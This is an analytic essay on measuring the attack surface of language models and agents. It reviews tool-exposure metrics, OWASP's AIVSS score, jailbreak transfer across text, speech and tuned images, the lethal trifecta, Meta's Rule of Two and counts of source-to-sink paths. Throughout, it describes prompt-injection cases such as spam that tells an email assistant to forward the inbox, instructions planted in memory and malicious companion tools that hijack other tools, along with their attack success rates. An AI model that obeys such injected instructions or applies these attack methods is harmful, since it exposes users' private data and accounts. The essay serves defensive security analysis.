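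These figures measure how much researchers have studied each entry point, not how dangerous it is. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the focus on conversational attacks to "methodological convenience", since such attacks can be tested without tools, memory or a second agent. An analyst who used the tallies as risk weights would rate the text box as the most dangerous entry point and reflection as posing no risk.

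### Counting the tools an agent can see

Iyer and Babu come closest to an attack surface measurement for agents. They label each tool low, medium or high risk, according to whether its effects are reversible, whether they are visible to outsiders and whether it transfers anything of value. Reading and searching are low risk, moving a file is medium, and sending email, deleting files and transferring money are high. For *V*, the set of tools visible to the model at a given step, they define three quantities:

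- AS(*V*) = the number of medium- and high-risk tools in *V*
- UE(*V*) = the number of those tools that still lack authorisation
- WAS(*V*) = the sum of the risk values of all tools in *V*, where low = 0, medium = 1 and high = 4

Authorisation here means a fact that a trusted step has to establish, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient.

Iyer and Babu explain the value of 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would already do that. With every tool visible, their benchmark has an AS of 26 and a WAS of 95, which implies 23 high-risk tools and three medium-risk ones. A value of 3 would have given a WAS of 72. The methods they compare would rank in the same order, so the choice matters little for that comparison, but the totals have no meaning outside the scheme.

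At every step, their own method, risk-aware causal gating, recalculates which tools are visible. It searches for the sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal with the lowest total weight, adding extra weight for risky tools, and shows the model only what comes next in that sequence. A risky tool stays hidden until its authorisation is in place. If that leaves nothing to show, the method offers a tool that can obtain the missing authorisation or, failing that, asks the user for help.

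The benchmark simulates 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of its 182 tasks, a risky tool looks useful before the agent is authorised to use it. For the attack test, Iyer and Babu planted instructions in content the agent reads. They used three phrasings for each of those 80 tasks, which made 240 attempts per method.

| Tools shown to the agent | AS per step | WAS per step | UE per task | Successful attacks |
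|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Tools whose required inputs are available | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Next step towards the goal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Next step, with risk gating | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% |

The agent completed every legitimate task under all five methods, which is a good argument for removing unneeded tools. The full set kept 26 risky tools visible to the agent at every step, but the tasks could be done with an average of about 0.2 visible.

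The attack results are much weaker evidence. The "agent" in this test was a simple program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever the targeted tool was visible, so the attack success rate measures nearly the same thing as the exposure that the study set out to reduce. Iyer and Babu chose this program as a worst case, and the test does check that the gating software hides the tools it should. It cannot show whether hiding tools makes a real model safer than its own refusals already do.

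Even in this favourable test, the count was a poor predictor of how many attacks succeeded. Showing only the ten best keyword matches hid about 90% of the risky tools, but every attack still worked. Adding risk gating to the next-step method lowered the count by only 0.02 but lowered the attack success rate by 25 percentage points. Success depended on whether one particular tool was visible at the moment of the attack, which the count doesn't measure.

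Iyer and Babu then replaced the program with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. Without risk gating, each model called a high-risk tool in 25% of attempts, exactly the share in which the targeted tool was visible. With gating, none did. This uniformity seems more likely to come from the set-up, though Iyer and Babu take it as confirmation of the method. Seven different models would hardly all call the tool every time it was visible if they had a real choice. The test forced the models to select a tool wherever the interface supported it, and the next-step method shows very few tools at once, so a model may have had no way to decline.

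Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the 25% reflects the 20 of 80 tasks in which they built a risky shortcut, and that they have not yet tried an independent benchmark. When they tested attackers who could forge the authorisation, success with gating returned to 25%. Gating still offers a narrow but useful guarantee that a model can't call a tool the surrounding software withholds. This guarantee doesn't cover the misuse of a tool after authorisation.

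Their count also gives no weight to tools that only read, so it counts exit points, even though the planted instructions reached the agent through emails and files it read. If the worked example followed the same rule, web fetch would score zero, and the model with web access would drop from 2.5 to 1.0, well below the multimodal model.

### OWASP's severity score

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to the announcement by Huang (2026), *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from a specific flaw and its score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, including its autonomy, tools, memory and contact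 with other agents. The sum of these ratings, *F*, determines how much to add:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (*F* ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw that attackers already exploit, 0.97 for one with a working demonstration and 0.5 for one that is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

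Tools and autonomy are two of ten equally weighted features. An agent scores 0 for tools if it has no tools or only read access, 0.5 if it can also write within tight limits, and 1 if it has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers. For autonomy, it scores 0 if a human approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only where little is at stake, and 1 if it acts alone in live or critical systems.

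If an agent with weak defences has a flaw with a base score of 5.0 and a working demonstration, moving from read-only tools to broad ones adds 5 × 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.5 points. For a flaw that already scores 9.4, the same change adds only 0.06. Giving the agent control of cloud servers raises the score no more than letting it remember things between sessions, a weighting many security engineers would dispute.

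Together, the ten features can make a flaw much more severe. In one of OWASP's examples, an insider corrupts the document store of a public relations agent. The flaw has a base score of 5.8, or medium severity, and the agent's features add up to 7.5. This produces an uplift of 3.1 points and a final score of 8.9, the top of the high band. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, autonomy or memory, because patching the flaw alone would barely lower the risk. Counting entry points would lead to the same advice.

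The score is less suited to comparing whole systems. It applies to one flaw at a time, so somebody must already have found or imagined the flaw. OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but the distances between them aren't meaningful, and tells users not to average them or interpret differences within a severity band. The range of inputs is also not one of the ten features, so adding image uploads changes the score only if the assessor decides that they affect another feature, such as the agent's use of context. A web reader adds nothing to the tools rating, as in Iyer and Babu's count.

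### Listing an agent's tools from outside

All these methods assume that the analyst has a complete list of entry points. A developer can usually get one from the agent's configuration, although OWASP names the lack of an authoritative inventory as itself a risk. Manadhata and Wing also wanted buyers to be able to compare products, but a buyer may not have access to the configuration.

SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025) tested whether an outsider can find out which tools an agent has by asking it. Its program, Agent Interrogator, uses a language model to question an agent about its general capabilities and then about the specific tools behind each one. The researcher ran it 20 times against each of three versions of a deliberately insecure banking agent. The basic version had two tools, another had those two plus a set of Gmail tools, and a control version had none.

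The program found both tools of the basic agent in 19 of the 20 runs and missed both in the other. It never reported a tool for the agent that had none. On the extended agent, it found the first nine tools in every run but later ones less reliably. It found a tool for removing a label from an email in 75% of runs and one for replying to an email in only 45%. The researcher attributes the misses to the test's limit of five rounds of questions, which was too low for such a long list.

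Repeating the interrogation should help. If each run has an independent 45% chance of finding the reply tool, four runs together have a 91% chance. Without repetition, an outsider will tend to undercount the tools of the agents that have the most, making these agents look closer in size to small ones than they are. The reply tool is also an exit point through which an agent could send private data to an attacker, so missing it could matter more than an undercount of one suggests.

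The list has other problems. The program sometimes recorded the same tool twice, once under a garbled name, which would inflate a count, and it did not question tools that were themselves agents with their own tools. A banking agent built to be insecure may also answer such questions more freely than a commercial product would. And a tool's name doesn't show which accounts its credentials can open, so even a buyer with a complete list would have to ask the operator for that information, which determines the damage values.

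## The case that the model's behaviour, not the number of entry points, sets the risk

In a language model, text, images and speech all become vectors in one sequence, and one network processes them. If an attacker can get that network to answer a forbidden request, typing, speaking and uploading a picture may all exploit the same weakness. In that case, an attacker could still exploit it by typing after the microphone button was removed. Adding up the weights of entry points makes sense only if each one contributes its own risk, which is roughly true of ordinary software, where different inputs usually go to different code with different bugs.

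The contrast is one of degree, since programs have shared code too. Munaiah and Meneely paid particular attention to the inner parts of a program where several routes meet. In a language model, nearly all of the computation happens where routes meet.

A text box also admits far more inputs than anyone could list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens. The possible image uploads are just as hard to list. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took two altered pictures that had each jailbroken the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and found a continuous path of other pictures between them. All 21 pictures they sampled along the path also jailbroke the model.

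On this view, the number of entry points matters much less than how readily the model complies with attacks, which only attack tests can measure. A new entry point may also add little risk if existing attacks already succeed on most requests. For example, if text attacks succeed on 90 of 100 requests, image uploads can add at most ten more.

### What sharing does to a sum

Suppose attacks through the text box have a 0.3 chance of breaking a request, and attacks through images and audio have a 0.2 chance each. The chance that at least one of the three works depends on how often they succeed on the same requests.

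| Relation between the entry points | Calculation | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| No request breaks in more than one way | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.700 |
| Independent | 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8) | 0.552 |
| Fully overlapping | The highest of the three | 0.300 |

Adding up the risk from each entry point is right only if their weaknesses don't overlap, which is the least plausible case for a single network. If the weaknesses overlap fully, images and audio add nothing for an attacker who can type.

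To tell whether text and image attacks succeed independently or on the same requests, a tester needs to know which requests succeeded through each entry point. Out of 100 requests, 30 would succeed through text and 20 through images. About six would succeed through both if the two were independent, and all 20 would if they overlapped fully.

Extra attempts alone break more requests, so the tester also needs to run a second round of text attacks. Image attacks are evidence of a separate weakness only to the extent that they break more additional requests than that second round does.

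### Text attacks read aloud

Chen and colleagues proved that if a model represents the written and spoken versions of a set of attacks similarly enough, the two versions must succeed at similar rates. They call this "the alignment curse", because developers train models to represent speech and text alike.

Their measure of similarity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, δ, between the internal vectors that the two versions produce. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The bound is

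|chance of an unsafe reply to audio − chance of an unsafe reply to text| ≤ √(δ/2)

The proof relies on the shared network, which processes the same internal vectors in the same way whether they came from speech or text. The chance of an unsafe reply is therefore the average, over those vectors, of a quantity between 0 and 1. Such averages under two distributions can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(δ/2).

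Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when δ is below 2. When a voice system feeds a perfect transcript to a text model, δ is zero and a spoken attack works exactly as often as a typed one.

Chen and colleagues estimated δ for three kinds of attack on the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The scores in the table are average ratings, from 0 to 1, of how specifically and convincingly the replies answered the harmful requests, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

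| Attack | δ | Largest difference allowed | Text score | Spoken score | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Automated search for strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Rewriting as a formatted task (ReNeLLM) | 3.33 | 1.29, so no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The first two results fit the bound, although the comparison is rough because the bound applies to the chance of an unsafe reply, not to this score. The third shows that δ is a poor guide to the size of the drop. ReNeLLM's score fell about as much as AutoDAN-Turbo's when read aloud, even though ReNeLLM's divergence was 15 times as large.

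The estimates of δ may also be too low, because the researchers first compressed each internal vector to 15 numbers to make the estimates stable. Compression can hide a difference between speech and text but can't create one, so the true bound may be looser than the table suggests.

The main experiment used 100 harmful requests and five models: three from the Qwen family, InteractiveOmni and an audio version of GPT-4o. Text attacks scored higher on average than their spoken versions:

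| Attack | Average text score | Average spoken score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Four attacks designed for audio averaged between 0.23 and 0.62, so none did better than reading a persuasion attack aloud. This is good evidence that speech inherits weaknesses from text, but weaker evidence that audio has few weaknesses of its own, because the methods were not given equal numbers of attempts. Two of the text methods could revise a prompt over up to 20 rounds, while one audio method had ten edited recordings per request and another had three fixed templates.

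Transfer failed in two ways. ReNeLLM relies on punctuation and line breaks, which speech software drops or reads out inconsistently. Its score fell less on Qwen3-Omni (0.88 to 0.74) and GPT-4o (0.80 to 0.69), the most capable models in the study. InteractiveOmni resisted the spoken versions of all three attacks, with AutoDAN-Turbo's score, for example, falling from 0.94 to 0.33. The estimated divergences for this model were all above 3. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it, because the bound makes no prediction in that range.

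The weaknesses also carried over between models. Chen and colleagues took text attacks that had scored at least 0.75 against Qwen3-Omni and played spoken versions to the other four models. The persuasion attacks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for two audio-only attacks aimed directly at those models. An attacker could therefore prepare attacks in text on one model and use them against a voice-only assistant that runs on another.

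Resistance to harmful requests also seems to carry over from text to speech. For plain requests, the average harm score was almost equally low in both, although replies without a refusal phrase were more common in speech (26%) than in writing (10%). The same bound implies that a successful defence against text attacks should also protect against their spoken versions when δ is small. A developer who retrains a model to resist persuasion may therefore protect several entry points at once, whereas fixing the image parser in ordinary software does not protect the login page. The retraining would not protect against attacks that manipulate the sound itself.

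None of this shows how much the entry points overlap. The bound compares the two sets of attacks as wholes, so text and speech could succeed equally often but on different requests. The published scores are averages over all requests, so they can't rule that out.

### Finer control through images and sound

Images and sound may still give an attacker more precise control than text does, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount while text can change only by whole tokens. An attacker with access to a model's internals can calculate which small changes to an image make a harmful reply more likely, and apply thousands of them at once.

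Early results made image attacks look far more effective than text attacks. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make models produce particular toxic phrases. The better of two text methods succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open model trained to avoid such output. Images tuned for the attack succeeded every time on all the image-reading models in the study, some of which used Vicuna as their language model.

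Carlini and colleagues suspected that the text attacks were failing because they were weak, rather than because the model was strong. To check, they built test cases on GPT-2 for which a brute-force search had found a working attack. The better method found a solution in only 11% of these cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They predicted that improved text attacks would catch up. The next month, Zou and colleagues published a method that tuned strings of text on open models and used them to break GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. The gap between 100% and 8% was therefore largely due to the weakness of text attacks in early 2023.

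Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured the advantage of continuous input more directly. The attacker in this study could alter a model's activations, the internal vectors that represent its input. Fort found that the longest output an attacker could dictate word for word grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

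longest dictated output = κ × tokens controlled

In the Pythia family of open models, an attacker who controlled the activations of one token could determine between 24 and 128 output tokens (κ), depending on the model. An attacker who could only swap tokens in the smallest Pythia model needed about eight input tokens to determine one output token. Per token, control over activations was about 200 times as powerful.

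Fort's explanation is that activations hold more information than tokens. In that model, each token's activations are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits. Text was still more efficient per bit, since the attacker needed about 8 bits of text to control one bit of output, compared with about 22 bits of activations.

If Fort's result holds for real images, an analyst shouldn't count a text box and an image upload as one entry point each, because the image lets in much more data. But Fort's experiment differs greatly from an image attack. Fort's attacker wrote directly into the activations, while a picture has to pass through an encoder that limits which activations it can produce. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the task was to make them output random strings of tokens rather than overcome a refusal.

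Later work attacked refusals through real image and audio encoders. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) had already shown that an attacker with access to the vision encoder alone could make harmless-looking images that got past text-only safety training. In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) tuned images and sounds until their vectors resembled those of a written request. The open model LLaVA-1.5 13B gave harmful answers to 2.7% of the written requests in one benchmark. With tuned images, usually paired with harmless-looking text, the highest success rates were 81.3% and 86.6% on two benchmarks.

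The model refused a written request but answered an image with a very similar internal representation, so its refusal training evidently didn't cover the image. This is some evidence against the claim that all inputs share the same weaknesses. However, the models are now old, and the attacker needed access to some of their components.

Optimisation can greatly raise an attack's success rate even without continuous input. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, attacked SpeechGPT, an older model that converts sound into discrete tokens before processing it. Searching over those tokens raised the success rate from 23% for ordinary spoken requests to 89%. The gain came from using the model's feedback to guide the search, and an attacker can run the same kind of search on text.

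A picture's content can also matter more than the tuning of its pixels. In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) paired harmful requests with related pictures and attacked the open model MiniGPT-4. The attack succeeded 45% of the time with unaltered pictures, 46% with random noise added, and 60% with tuned pixels. Tuning therefore accounted for only 15 of the 60 percentage points.

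### Whether tuned images work on other models

Most attackers can't access a commercial model's weights, so they have to tune an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. For a while, the evidence suggested that it wouldn't. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models that read images and text. The images jailbroke every model they were tuned on but had little or no effect on others, even when the researchers tuned one image on eight models at once.

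The images transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models differed only in some extra training data, an image tuned on one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was tuned on. Images tuned on eight very similar models usually transferred strongly to a ninth. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that more general transfer was impossible.

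Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation. Suppose that two networks compute exactly the same function but that the internal vectors of one are a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. A change made directly to the internal vectors of one network, however, points in the wrong direction in the other. If the rotation is random and the vectors have *H* dimensions, the typical effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

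√(2 ÷ (π*H*))

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is roughly 1%, and it is as likely to reduce the harm as to increase it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text acts like a change to the input, because models trained on similar text respond to it similarly. Tuned images act more like a change to the internal vectors, because each model learns its own way of translating images for its language model. In their tests, text strings tuned on two image-reading models worked up to 100% of the time on some of 14 other models and never on others. Attacks that skipped the translation step by tuning the vectors that enter the language model also transferred. Real models differ by more than a rotation, and the study covered only models that attach a separate image encoder to a language model.

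More recent attacks have transferred much better. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, reported that a single tuned image succeeded up to 93% of the time on some models, and that images tuned on several models also worked on model designs not used in the tuning. The puzzle pictures in *GAMBIT* (2026), built to break GPT-4o, also broke Gemini 2.5 Flash in 93% and 83% of cases in two categories of request. Transfer is less surprising with *GAMBIT* because any model that can solve the puzzle receives the same message, as it would from text.

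Li and colleagues' pictures succeeded in 52% of cases against GPT-4o, 69% against Gemini and 36% against the Chinese model ERNIE. They averaged 52%, not far above the 45% for a simpler attack that prints the request in a picture and needs no tuning. Much of this success probably also came from what the pictures showed, since untuned pictures did so well on MiniGPT-4.

The results from Zhang and colleagues are harder to explain that way. They tuned images on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on current commercial models in September and October 2026:

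| Target model | Tuned images | Request printed in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 41.9% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% | 19.7% |

The images also succeeded in 70% and 79% of cases on two other open models. To help the attack, the researchers trained small classifiers on each target's past behaviour to predict how it would respond, so an attacker would need to query the target first. But a rival method that makes images less dependent on the features of one model reached 66% and 75% on the same two models, so transfer probably doesn't depend entirely on the classifiers.

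The 2024 finding no longer holds in general, and tuned images are now a practical way to attack commercial models. It is less clear whether they are better than text attacks, because Zhang and colleagues compared them only with plain written requests and other image attacks, not with text attacks of equal budget. Attackers now need less access to exploit an image upload than they did in 2024, but a count of entry points would not show this change, because the upload is still one entry point.

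### Counting with overlap

People who count entry points can accept most of this evidence and still defend the list, because they can account for shared weaknesses by combining the weights differently. In the earlier worked example, a model with text, image and audio input scored 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. If the three fully share their weaknesses, the analyst can use the highest weight instead of the sum, which gives 1.0. Web access would keep its separate weight of 1.5, because it lets in a different attacker.

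Using the highest weight instead of adding the weights also makes the comparison more stable. With simple addition, the multimodal model overtook the model with text and web access, which scored 2.5, once the weight for images and audio rose above 0.75. With the highest weight, this happens only when the weight for images and audio rises above 2.5.

The list of entry points also shows who can reach a weakness. An audio input may give an attacker nothing new in a chat product with a text box, but it is the only way into a voice assistant without a keyboard. The same weakness can also need different defences at different entry points. A filter that checks typed messages won't catch the same words in a recording or a picture, so the developer needs to know every place where they could enter.

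The list of entry points doesn't show how often attacks through different entry points succeed on the same requests. An analyst who has only the separate success rates, such as 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, can say only that the combined rate lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Narrowing that range requires attack results for each request, which the analyst can't get from the design alone.

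## The case for measuring what an attacker can reach

A developer who has only a design can't tell how often attacks on the model will succeed, but can work out what would happen if one did. Supporters of the third view therefore assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model may be able to control what it does, and they measure which harmful actions this would allow. On this view, an assistant that reads email from strangers and can forward the user's messages is dangerous even if fooling it takes many tries.

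### Why assume that the model can be misled

The record of past defences is the best argument for this assumption. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study that tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 500 human participants in a competition defeated all 12.

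An attacker who can keep trying has a good chance of getting past even a filter that stops 95% of attacks. Dehghantanha therefore advises operators to assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits how much the worker can refund.

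Such limits also help when there is no attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that an agent may carry a sensitive value from one tool to another, or exceed its task, because its credentials allow it. Restricting the credentials works the same way whether the cause is an attack, a malfunction or too much initiative.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

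The best-known rule of thumb built on this idea comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal a user's data from an agent that combines three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker controls;
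- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

An email tool can provide all three capabilities, since the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the tool can send messages. The third, sending data out, is easy to overlook because any web request can carry stolen data, even one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This suggests that they found it easier to block that route than to make the model reliably resist an attacker's instructions.

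Meta turned the idea into a design rule, modelled partly on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser engineers not to combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
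- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Willison welcomed the addition, because his trifecta covers only data theft.

In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders (removing A), by running it where it has no sensitive data (removing B), or by requiring a person to approve each message to an unfamiliar recipient (restricting C). An agent can also change configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

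An agent with A and C but not B may still seem dangerous, since a planted instruction could make it delete or publish something. Meta responds that B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without B can't change anything important. The rule therefore depends heavily on what the developer considers sensitive.

### Counting the paths

These rules only separate acceptable designs from unacceptable ones. To compare designs more finely, an analyst can count the paths from an untrusted source to a consequential action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a source as a tool call whose output may bring attacker-controlled data into the agent's context. A sink is a tool call whose input can cause side effects, such as running code, leaking data or changing a file. Because the model reads everything in one context, any source can influence any sink. The number of paths is therefore

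paths = untrusted sources × consequential actions

Suppose an agent has three tools that read outside content (web search, shared documents and an inbox) and two that take actions outside the system (sending email and making payments).

| Tools available | Sources | Actions | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers and two outward tools | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| The same, plus a fourth reader | 4 | 2 | 8 |
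| The original five, plus a calculator | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| The three readers only | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A fourth reader would add the same amount to any system's score under a simple sum of damage-effort weights. Here it adds two paths because the agent has two outward tools, and it would add none if the agent had none. Image input likewise adds two paths to this agent if users might upload pictures made by strangers, but it adds none to a chat model that can't act.

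For data theft, the analyst can count the tools that read outside content, the tools that open private data, and the tools that send data out, then multiply the three counts. If the product is above zero, the system has at least one tool of each kind, a combination known as the lethal trifecta.

Looking at tools one at a time would miss most dangerous combinations. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. They flagged 5,666 from their descriptions and confirmed 1,062 by running them. Of the confirmed tools, 487 could read outside content, 406 could reach private data and 190 could send data out. Only 19 filled more than one of these roles, including two that filled all three, but choosing one tool for each role gives about 37.6 million combinations.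 No agent has all these tools, but a user who installs a few from different servers can easily create a dangerous combination that no single supplier intended.

### Evidence that tools interact

In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether one malicious tool could interfere with others available to the same agent. They studied 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two widely used frameworks for building agents. They began with 281 but left out those that were hard to set up or required a paid account.

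For each target, their program generated a malicious companion tool and gave an agent tasks that called for the target. It tested for three outcomes. In hijacking, the agent used the malicious tool immediately before or after the target. In harvesting, the malicious tool also obtained data related to the target's work, and in polluting, it corrupted the target's input or results.

| Framework | Tools tested | Hijacked | Harvested | Polluted |
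|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Llama-Index | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 66 | 50 (76%) | 48 (73%) | 45 (68%) |

A target counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, with the malicious tool placed either before or after it. The attack therefore had at least ten tries at each target, which makes the totals higher than a single-try rate would be. The extra tries made little difference to the hijacking result, because when the malicious tool came first, the median success rate among the hijacked tools was 100% in both frameworks. Polluting was less reliable than hijacking.

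The attacks also got past existing defences. On a sample of ten targets, with the malicious tool placed first, hijacking succeeded in 78% of attempts without a defence and in 60% to 77% with a defence, depending on which of the four was used. None of the defences lowered the harvesting rate when the malicious tool was in that position.

These results support the claim that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent has. But the attack requires the developer to have already installed a malicious tool, which is a stronger requirement than planting text on a web page.

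They also complicate the worked example. After refining its attacks, the program hijacked a tool that returns the current date in 44% of attempts and one that queries Wolfram Alpha, a calculation service, in 66%. A calculator adds no paths only if the developer trusts its supplier. A malicious calculator is both a source, because the model reads its description and its replies, and a way out, because the agent passes data to it. Adding it to the original five tools would raise the number of paths from six to 4 × 3 = 12.

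### Jailbreaks fall outside the count

A chat model that reads no outside content and calls no tools has no paths, and letting its user send images and audio keeps the count at zero. Users can still jailbreak it into giving answers that are themselves harmful, so a path count can't show whether a multimodal chat model is more exposed to jailbreaks than a text-only one.

Including jailbreaks by treating the user as an untrusted source and the displayed answer as a consequential action would turn the count of paths into a count of entry points, with the same problem of shared weaknesses. A text-only model would have one path, and a model with text, image and audio inputs would have three.

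Willison replies that jailbreaking is a different issue from prompt injection. He worries that developers who confuse the two will ignore prompt injection, because they don't care whether a model embarrasses its vendor. Meta likewise says its rule doesn't protect against "attacker uplift", the help a model gives to someone with harmful aims. This is a reasonable limit for a rule about agents, but it means developers need another measure for jailbreaks.

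### Deciding which actions matter

The count also depends on which actions the analyst considers consequential. In the worked example, reclassifying one harmless tool as consequential adds three paths.

Experts disagree about tools' risk labels. Two people who rated the tools in Iyer and Babu's benchmark differed over whether creating an email draft was low or medium risk, and over whether updating a calendar event was high risk when it could move a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that their labels don't capture when a tool that is harmless alone becomes dangerous in a sequence.

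*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that any injection causing real harm must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability the agent was not supposed to have. That seems too narrow. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a malicious tool changed a request for Netflix's share price into one for Nike's. A trading agent misled in this way could buy the wrong shares with a tool it was allowed to use. A person can also act on a false answer without the agent calling any tool, although Meta classes misinformation as a lower-consequence outcome.

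Even with perfect labels, a path can be hard to see. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) argues that analysts must examine the operations in the surrounding program and also trace how an agent's inputs can influence its capabilities. *PACE* (2026) adds that when an agent has lasting memory, the source and the sink can occur in different turns. A web page might plant an instruction in memory on Monday that causes the agent to send an email on Friday. Starting a new session, as Meta recommends, doesn't cut that path unless the agent's memory is also cleared or treated as untrusted.

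Iyer and Babu choose the higher risk level in doubtful cases, because labelling a harmless tool as risky adds only an extra authorisation step, while the opposite mistake can expose a dangerous one. This is sensible for a handful of tools, but if an agent asks for approval too often, people may stop reading the requests. Meta itself warns about users who confirm blindly. An analyst who removes a path from the count because a person must approve the action assumes that the person will check the request.

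### Likely and unlikely paths

A count of attack paths gives the same value to a path that attackers can exploit half the time and one they can almost never exploit. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that was hidden in an email and worked in 50% of tests. It also reports that most of the data-theft attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. A developer who improves those refusals makes the product safer without changing the count.

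An attack's success also depends on the model. Li and colleagues tried their LangChain attacks on three models with the same tools. When the malicious tool was placed first, hijacking succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-OSS 120B and 26% on Llama-4-Scout. Llama-4-Scout's rate was lower because it often misunderstood how the tools fitted together or made invalid calls, not because it was more cautious. The researchers conclude that models with stronger reasoning tend to be more vulnerable to this attack, but three models, all now old, are weak evidence for a trend.

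The number of paths also isn't a measure of the combined risk. Every path runs through the same model, so several may rely on the same weakness, as text and speech inputs can.

Some designs narrow a path without removing it. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports written by strangers. A separate model with no access to files or the network reads each report and checks whether it describes a particular kind of fault. The software passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the main agent. An attacker who hijacks the separate model can still get a real bug ignored, but can't dictate an email or a command. The main agent receives at most about 1.6 bits of information from each report, yet a raw count of paths would still include this one.

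An analyst can refine this count by drawing the paths as a graph, as Dehghantanha does, and labelling each step with the attacker's technique and the conditions it requires. The graph helps the analyst see where one safeguard would block several paths. The analyst can also test whether outside content actually influences an action. *Ghost in the Agent* provides 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks for checking tools that detect this influence. The attacker's content reaches or affects the action in half of them.

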